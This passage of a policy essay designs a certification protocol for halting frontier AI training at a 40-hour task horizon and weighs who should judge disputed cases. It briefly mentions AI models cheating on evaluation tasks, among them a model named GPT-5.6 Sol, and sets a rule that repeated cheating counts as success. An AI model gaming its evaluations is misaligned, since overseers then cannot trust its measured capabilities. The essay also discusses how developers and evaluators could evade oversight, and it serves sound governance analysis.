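A plan for the 40-hour clause combines these pieces. The numbers are examples, and the drafters have decided that a missed halt is nine times as bad as a false one.

1. The suite keeper deposits the tasks, human times, scoring code and curve-fitting code with the certifier, and publishes a hash of the whole package.
2. The parties publish the test plan. It names the scaffold, allows 2.5 million tokens and eight attempts per task, and requires a version of the model without safeguards.
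3. Every month, each developer lists its training runs above an agreed size, with a hash of every saved checkpoint. A lottery picks one checkpoint, and the developer has seven days to provide access.
4. Another lottery picks the evaluator, who receives a flat fee from the common fund.
5. The runner completes the test and the graders mark it within 14 days. The runner records every attempt, including those that crash.
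6. Two graders separately read every transcript from tasks longer than eight hours and a random fifth of the rest. If the model cheated, the runner repeats the attempt once with stricter instructions. If it cheats again, the attempt counts as a success.
7. The certifier has five days to run the deposited code and apply a published correction for the limited token budget. If the chance that the true horizon exceeds 40 hours is above 10%, the certifier signs "reached" and training stops.
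8. A second evaluator repeats a random fifth of all tests, and every test with a result above 15 hours.
9. The developer can appeal within a week by identifying a specific fault. Training stays stopped until the appeal body rules.

The correction in step 7 makes a large difference. If full elicitation raises horizons by the same proportion as in the earlier example, from 34 hours to 43, the certifier multiplies each reading by about 1.26. If the uncertainty is also the same as for the 34-hour result, training stops at a reading of about 21 hours. The parties should know this figure before they sign.

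The rule on cheating also has a drawback. It would have halted the developer of GPT-5.6 Sol in June unless the repeats had been clean, even though METR didn't consider that model a significant advance. But the rule would also give developers a strong reason to fix the cheating before the test.

No test goes exactly to plan, so the runner and graders also keep a log of deviations. For a model close to the 21-hour reading, the log might contain the following.

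| Day | The plan | What happened | Who knew the score? | Reading before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Eight attempts per task | A server failed during two attempts, and the runner repeated them | Nobody | 20 hours, 20 hours |
| 8 | Deposited scoring code | The code rejected correct answers that ended in a space, and the graders corrected this in every run | Nobody | 20 hours, 22 hours |
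| 17 | Deposited human times | The developer showed that a task listed at 30 hours takes most people 12 | Everybody | 22 hours, 20 hours |

The second and third entries would each change the certificate, and both corrections may be right. But the graders made theirs before anyone had calculated a score, while the developer found the mistake in the human times after learning that it was about to lose. The protocol can accept any correction that people make without knowing the score, and accept later ones only if they leave the certificate unchanged. Any other correction goes to the appeal body while training stays stopped.

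Some events won't fit any provision of the plan. For example, it has no procedure for two models that can finish 50-hour tasks only as a pair. When this happens, the runner should stop, write down the problem before looking at any scores, and list the reasonable ways to continue. In this case, she could test each model alone or test them as one system. The certifier applies the decision rule to each option, and if they all give the same answer, that answer is the certificate. If they don't, training stops for up to 30 days while the appeal body uses its judgment to choose one of the listed options. Its choice governs every later case of the same kind until the parties amend the plan.

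### Where the protocol could fail

The most immediate problem is finding enough evaluators. If five developers each submit one checkpoint a month, that makes 60 tests a year. Repeating a fifth of them adds 12. At two weeks each, the 72 tests take 144 weeks, enough to keep three teams busy all year. Results above 15 hours would add more work, and public models have already passed that level. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, but few organisations can test a leading AI model properly. With a lottery among only three teams, a developer has a one-in-three chance of guessing its evaluator. The developer could also keep on good terms with all three, for instance by hiring their staff. Barring evaluators from working for a developer for a year or two after testing its models would help, but would also make them harder to recruit.

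Developers also control access. Assigning evaluators at random does little good if the developer can refuse the evaluator or limit what she sees, so the agreement needs the anti-doping rule that a refusal counts as a violation. A developer that grants access to everything on its list but leaves its best model off the list is harder to deal with. An attested certificate can show customers that they are using the tested model, but a model used only internally has no customers to check it. Inspectors would need to compare the listed training runs with the company's chips and electricity use, and they would notice a large run much more easily than a few weeks of fine-tuning.

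Back-checks deter collusion less when each certificate is worth more. An evaluator who falsifies 12 tests, each with a 20% chance of a back-check, has a 93% chance of facing at least one. But a developer close to the limit may need only one false certificate, which would have an 80% chance of avoiding a back-check. Step 8 therefore requires a repeat of every result above 15 hours. This rule doesn't catch an evaluator who falsely reports 14 hours, so the threshold for a repeat should also take account of the developer's published forecast and its previous model. The second evaluator should come from another organisation, ideally one that never tests for the same developer. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the back-checks weren't eligible to audit those factories.

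The process also adds a delay of 26 days: seven for access, 14 for the test and five for the certificate. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 18% in 26 days, so a checkpoint that would measure 34 hours when the lottery picks it could have a 40-hour successor before anyone signs the certificate. The developer could pause the run during the test, but this is expensive if it happens every month. Lowering the limit by about 15%, from 40 hours to 34, is simpler and offsets the growth on average, but it doesn't protect against a sudden jump.

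New kinds of model are the hardest to plan for. Thomas and colleagues advise researchers to specify in advance what they will do when an unfamiliar model family appears. Their template also has a rule for abandoning a model that gives too many unusable answers and moving on to the next one. That rule suits research but not a halt, because the model that the tests don't fit may well be the most capable one. The plan for a halt could instead require open-ended testing by two teams, with the higher result counting, if the registered scaffold fails on more than 10% of attempts or the developer reports a new training method.

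That brings back the discretion the plan was meant to remove, at the moment when the result matters most. The teams would choose their own prompts, tools and budget for a model nobody has tested before. Separation of duties, the lottery, the back-check and the log would still apply, so the teams would have to make those choices in front of people with the standing to object. Pre-registration would help much less, because the parties could fix in advance only how long the teams have and what happens if they run out of time.

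## Who should hold the judgment that remains

The protocol for the 40-hour clause still gives people authority over the cases that its plan doesn't fit. Six candidates could hold this authority.

| Candidate | Knowledge of the model | Independence | Speed | Answers to | Would rival states accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best | None | Hours | Its board and investors | No |
| Private evaluator | Good, if the developer cooperates | Partial | Weeks | Its funders | Probably not |
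| National agency | Good, if the law compels access | From the company, but not from the government | Days to weeks | Elected politicians and courts | Not as a judge of their own companies |
| International technical body | Whatever governments let it see | Fairly strong | Days | Its member states | Most likely |
| Committee of states | Second-hand | None, since members vote their interests | Days to years | Each member's government | Yes, if they have a vote |
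| Court on review | Whatever the parties present | Strong | Months, apart from interim orders | Higher courts | Not as a judge of their own companies |

The people who know a model best usually have the largest stake in it, and the organizations that rival governments might trust have the least access to it.

### Companies and embedded evaluators

A developer can act faster than anyone else and on better information. OpenAI announced restrictions on Astra the day after it concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities. But a developer that certifies its own models has a conflict of interest, which can cause problems even under a regulator, as it has in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some employees of aircraft makers to approve designs on its behalf. Boeing employees in this role did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. They understood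 the aircraft, but Boeing paid their salaries, and in a 2016 internal survey, 39% of those who responded reported possible undue pressure. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. The arrangement is meant to give them the developer's information without its conflict of interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work on this basis and would publish its risk assessments. One of Anthropic's criteria is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company gave the six evaluators equipment and office space but kept its power to require redactions.

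This access matters a great deal for a rule about training, because a certifier who sees only finished models can't stop the training that produced them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that tests of a final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged in September.

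Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it is not, because METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would have to step aside.

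The field is so small that strict rules on social ties would disqualify a large share of the people who can do this work. Lack of authority is a more serious problem for a certifier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but those supervisors work for the government and a bank can't remove them.

Even legal authority doesn't help if nobody uses it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks. They had access and had noticed many of the problems, but they were slow to force the bank to fix them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on AI developers' decisions.

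In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it and Accenture, a consultancy that helps businesses deploy AI, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It also acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. A certifier who can stop a company's training shouldn't have to negotiate those terms with the company. Embedded evaluators are probably the best people to measure a model, but someone with legal power and an obligation to use it should act on their measurements.

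### Agencies and courts

A national agency can have that power. Legislators can let it demand access, fine a company that refuses, and order training to stop. They can also require it to publish its reasons, so that a court can check them and voters can hold the government responsible for them.

But an agency can be independent of a company and still want that company to succeed. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of complaints that it put promotion first. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) writes that President Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. A certifier who reports to him could feel pressure to avoid a halt that might damage that legacy. A different government could use the same power over certification to punish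 a company it disliked.

Courts are better protected from both kinds of pressure, but judges know much less about AI and usually take months. They are more useful for checking an agency's decision than for making the first one. In the United States, federal courts have decided for themselves what an unclear statute means since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), so a judge would decide whether "any model" covers two 30-hour models that work as a pair. Judges defer much more to agencies on technical predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court held that they should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A court would therefore probably accept an agency's view of the 34-hour result if the agency explained it sensibly.

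Neither institution solves the problem of rival states. A US agency's certification won't make a Chinese developer stop, and the US government would be just as unlikely to accept a Chinese certificate for an OpenAI model.

### The nuclear test ban's division of roles

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 deals with mistrust between states by separating the data from the judgment about what it shows. Its drafters planned a network of 337 facilities to detect explosions underground, underwater and in the air, and to sample the air for radioactive material. Most now operate and send their data to a centre in Vienna, which passes it on to member states with lists of the events it has detected. The centre's staff can screen out events that look natural, such as earthquakes deeper than anyone could drill, but the treaty leaves each state to judge whether an event was a nuclear test.

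Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a state that suspects a nuclear test could request an on-site inspection. The treaty's 51-member Executive Council would then have 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 members would have to vote yes. No state has been able to use this procedure because the treaty can't enter into force until several more countries ratify it, including the United States and China.

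The division works well when the event is obvious. After North Korea's nuclear test in February 2013, member states had the first data in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test. Radioactive xenon, which can confirm that an explosion was nuclear, reached a detector in Japan 55 days after the test.

Doubtful events take longer to resolve. In August 1997, US officials suspected that Russia had tested a nuclear weapon at its Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists soon located the event under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres away, but the US government took until November to accept that it wasn't a nuclear explosion. If AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would grow by about two-thirds during a delay of that length.

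Committees of states can be even slower. By late 2003, the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors had documented Iran's failures to declare nuclear work, but the agency's board, made up of member governments, didn't formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005. Twelve of the board's 35 members abstained from that vote.

An AI halt could copy the part of the system that produces the data. An international body could run an agreed test and send every government the same results, so that no government had to rely on a rival's measurements. This would need far more cooperation than seismic monitoring does. A seismometer can detect an explosion from thousands of kilometres away without the consent of the country responsible, but testers can't measure a model's time horizon without access to the model. Governments that consider their best models strategic assets may refuse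 to give foreigners that access.

Leaving the verdict to each state works much less well for a halt. Two governments can disagree for years about whether a tremor was a bomb without making the treaty's data less useful. If they disagree about a 34-hour model, one country's developers stop while the other's continue, and the first country will probably soon let its own developers resume.

Drafters could keep the states' role but reverse the default. The technical body would apply the decision rule, a finding of "reached" would start the halt at once, and states could lift the halt only by a vote. Under the test ban's voting rule, an inspection needs 30 of 51 votes, so any 22 members can prevent one by withholding theirs. If lifting a halt also took 30 votes, any 22 members could keep it in force.

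When the test ban was negotiated, the United States wanted inspections to go ahead unless the council voted to stop them, while China wanted the council to approve each one. China's approach largely prevailed. But the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature three years earlier, uses the default the United States wanted. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member council vote against it within 12 hours. So governments can accept such a rule, but they have been reluctant to use it, and no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century. An AI halt would avoid that difficulty if routine tests triggered it and no government had to accuse another.

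### Whom the 2026 proposals would let decide

The main American laws and proposals of 2026 are domestic. Their testing provisions largely overlap, but they differ sharply on who could stop a training run.

| Law or proposal | Who examines the developer or its models | Who could stop training |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June | Federal agencies, if the developer offers access | The developer |
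| White House accord, September | The company's own team and an outside auditor it hires | The developer |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | The developer, with state bodies checking its claims | The developer |
| Amodei's principles, November | Agencies, testers they license, and embedded evaluators | A government agency |
| Lifland and colleagues' compute shares, August | Third-party auditors | Nobody case by case, because the law limits research computing in advance |
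| Lifland and colleagues' risk limit, August | Third-party risk assessors | The government, relying on the assessors' estimates |

The June order asks developers to give the government early access to some models. It doesn't let the government approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) reproduces most of the accord's text. Each company commits to four layers of control: monitoring of its models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring,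 an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the board committee ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The quoted wording contains no capability limit and doesn't mention stopping, so an auditor could report that every control worked on a model that should never have been built. The accord also creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

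According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee by 31 January, but there is no deadline for finishing an audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the question is fair because the company chooses its own auditor and the accord does not require that auditor to be licensed.

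California's law goes further because it is binding. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but no official can order a developer to stop training. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", but the legislature decides whether to change them.

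In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that companies design their own risk management under the law while government bodies verify the companies' claims. They think California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. They treat the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. That is a sensible aim, but it postpones the question of who should order a halt until a later law. The list of contributors also shows how small the pool of independent experts is. One has since moved to Anthropic, an adviser has moved to OpenAI, and another contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

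Amodei would give the government much more power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed legislation based on five principles, including mandatory risk assessments and embedded evaluators. Lifland (2026) quotes the details in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a reply from the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project. Government agencies or testers they license would examine frontier models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block its release, and even its training or use inside the company. Amodei wanted these decisions to follow a well-defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

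He also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Someone at the agency would have to decide whether a model measured at 43 hours is "significantly" more capable than one measured at 34, and how much longer the wait should be for a worrying model.

Lifland supported the power to block models but thought contested judgment calls "seem intractable to avoid" while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still preferred government judgment to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. He estimated that the waiting period, if it lasted 60 to 90 days and applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's voluntary version, a 14-day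 wait adopted as an experiment, would delay full automation by about two weeks if the company kept it up.

Whether any of this becomes law depends partly on the new Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to be more open to AI legislation, although the White House may resist it.

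### A checklist or an accountable judge

People who want effective limits disagree about how to handle the certifier's judgment. Some would reduce the certifier's job to checking a list, so that little judgment is left for anyone to influence. Others would admit that the certifier has discretion and give that discretion to a body that must publish its reasons and whose decisions can be appealed.

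The best example of a checklist is the second option in Lifland and colleagues' plan. Each company would have to devote minimum shares of its computing power to serving outside customers (perhaps 70%) and to safety research (perhaps 25%). At those shares, a company with 100,000 chips would have 5,000 left for everything else, including making its models more capable. Auditors would check how the company used its chips and wouldn't have to judge how capable any model was.

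They also wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research, which experts could argue about for weeks. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25%, so using it to gain an advantage would mostly help competitors. An auditor could check whether the company had complied by looking at what it published.

A checklist is quick to apply, leaves lobbyists little to influence, and may be the only kind of rule that rival states would trust each other to follow. A Chinese inspector has no reason to accept a US agency's judgment of "unacceptable risk", but could check a record of how a company used its chips.

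Someone still has to choose the 70% and the 25%, and Lifland and colleagues want the government to adjust the shares as it measures what AI can do. A share of computing power is also only a rough proxy for danger, because better algorithms can make 5,000 chips as productive as 50,000 used to be. The limit on pretraining loss had a similar weakness.

The plan's fourth option has the opposite problem. Outside assessors would estimate how much risk a company is creating, and the government would cap that risk, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, which implies about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99^12). Lifland and colleagues consider this close to ideal if the assessors do it well, but more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government because the estimates are subjective. If one assessor estimates 0.8% a month and another 1.2%, no experiment can show which is right,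 so the choice of assessor determines whether the company must stop.

The legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis argued in *Discretionary Justice* (1969) that governments couldn't do without discretion but had far more than they needed. He wanted rules to confine it, published reasons and criteria to structure it, and a second official or a court to check it.

Davis's approach seems right for a halt. A certifier who only checks a list would let training continue for the pair of 30-hour models that can finish 50-hour tasks together, because each model measures under 40 hours, even if everyone involved knows that the pair is what the drafters feared. A certifier with unlimited discretion could stop the pair, but could also excuse a single model that measured 90 hours. Under Davis's approach, the list would settle the case of the 90-hour model and, once it includes a decision rule, that of the 34-hour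 model too. The certifier would use discretion only for the pair, and would have to explain the decision in writing.

For a domestic halt, a national agency should hold the remaining discretion. Embedded evaluators would supply most of the evidence, which keeps measurement separate from certification, and a court would review the agency's reasons. The agency shouldn't be responsible for promoting AI, and its head should have a fixed term that a president can't cut short at will. For an international halt, the technical body and the reversed vote would work better.

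Written reasons will sometimes include secrets, such as how a company trained its model. The agency could publish a summary and give the full version to the court and to a legislative committee with security clearance. Anthropic refused to give a parliamentary committee METR's unredacted report, which suggests that the law would have to require such disclosure.

### While a dispute continues

An appeal is useful only if the agreement settles whether training continues during the appeal. If it does, a developer would benefit from appealing even with no chance of winning, as with requests for reruns. At the recent pace, if a model measures 40 hours when the certifier signs, its successor would measure about 58 hours by the end of a 60-day appeal. Keeping the halt in force avoids this, but a developer with a good case loses two months.

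US aviation law contains a useful compromise. When the FAA suspends or revokes a certificate, an appeal normally puts the order on hold. But if the FAA declares an emergency, the order takes effect at once. The certificate holder then has 48 hours to challenge that declaration before the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency. The Board must rule on the challenge within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60 days.

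A halt agreement could treat every certificate of "reached" as an emergency order. The five-day review would catch blatant mistakes, such as a certificate for the wrong checkpoint, and the 60-day limit would stop the appeal body from extending a halt by being slow. If drafters think a missed halt is nine times as bad as a false one, training should stay stopped during the appeal unless the developer has at least a 90% chance of winning, in which case the reviewers could lift the halt early. To make the rule fairer, a common fund could compensate a developer that wins at the end. The certifier shouldn't have to pay, because an agency that loses money whenever it wrongly orders a halt will order fewer of them.

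Amodei's waiting period could make some disputes less urgent. If a developer already can't use a new model for research for 60 days, the parties can spend that time arguing about the test result. This works only for a rule about using models. A rule that stops training still needs its own default, since the developer could otherwise keep training a successor during the dispute.

The appeal body also has to be able to hear cases. At the World Trade Organization, a country that loses a trade case can appeal, and the ruling doesn't take effect until the appeal ends. The United States blocked new appointments to the organisation's Appellate Body, which by December 2019 had too few members to hear new cases. A losing country could then delay the ruling indefinitely by appealing. Indonesia appealed in December 2022, after losing a case about its ban on exporting nickel ore.

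If a halt lapses during an appeal, a developer, or the government that protects it, could leave seats empty to prevent the halt from resuming. If the halt instead stayed in force, that incentive would disappear, but a rival could leave seats empty to make a mistaken halt permanent. The parties should therefore name substitutes when they sign the agreement, and draw one by lot whenever a seat has been empty for more than a week.
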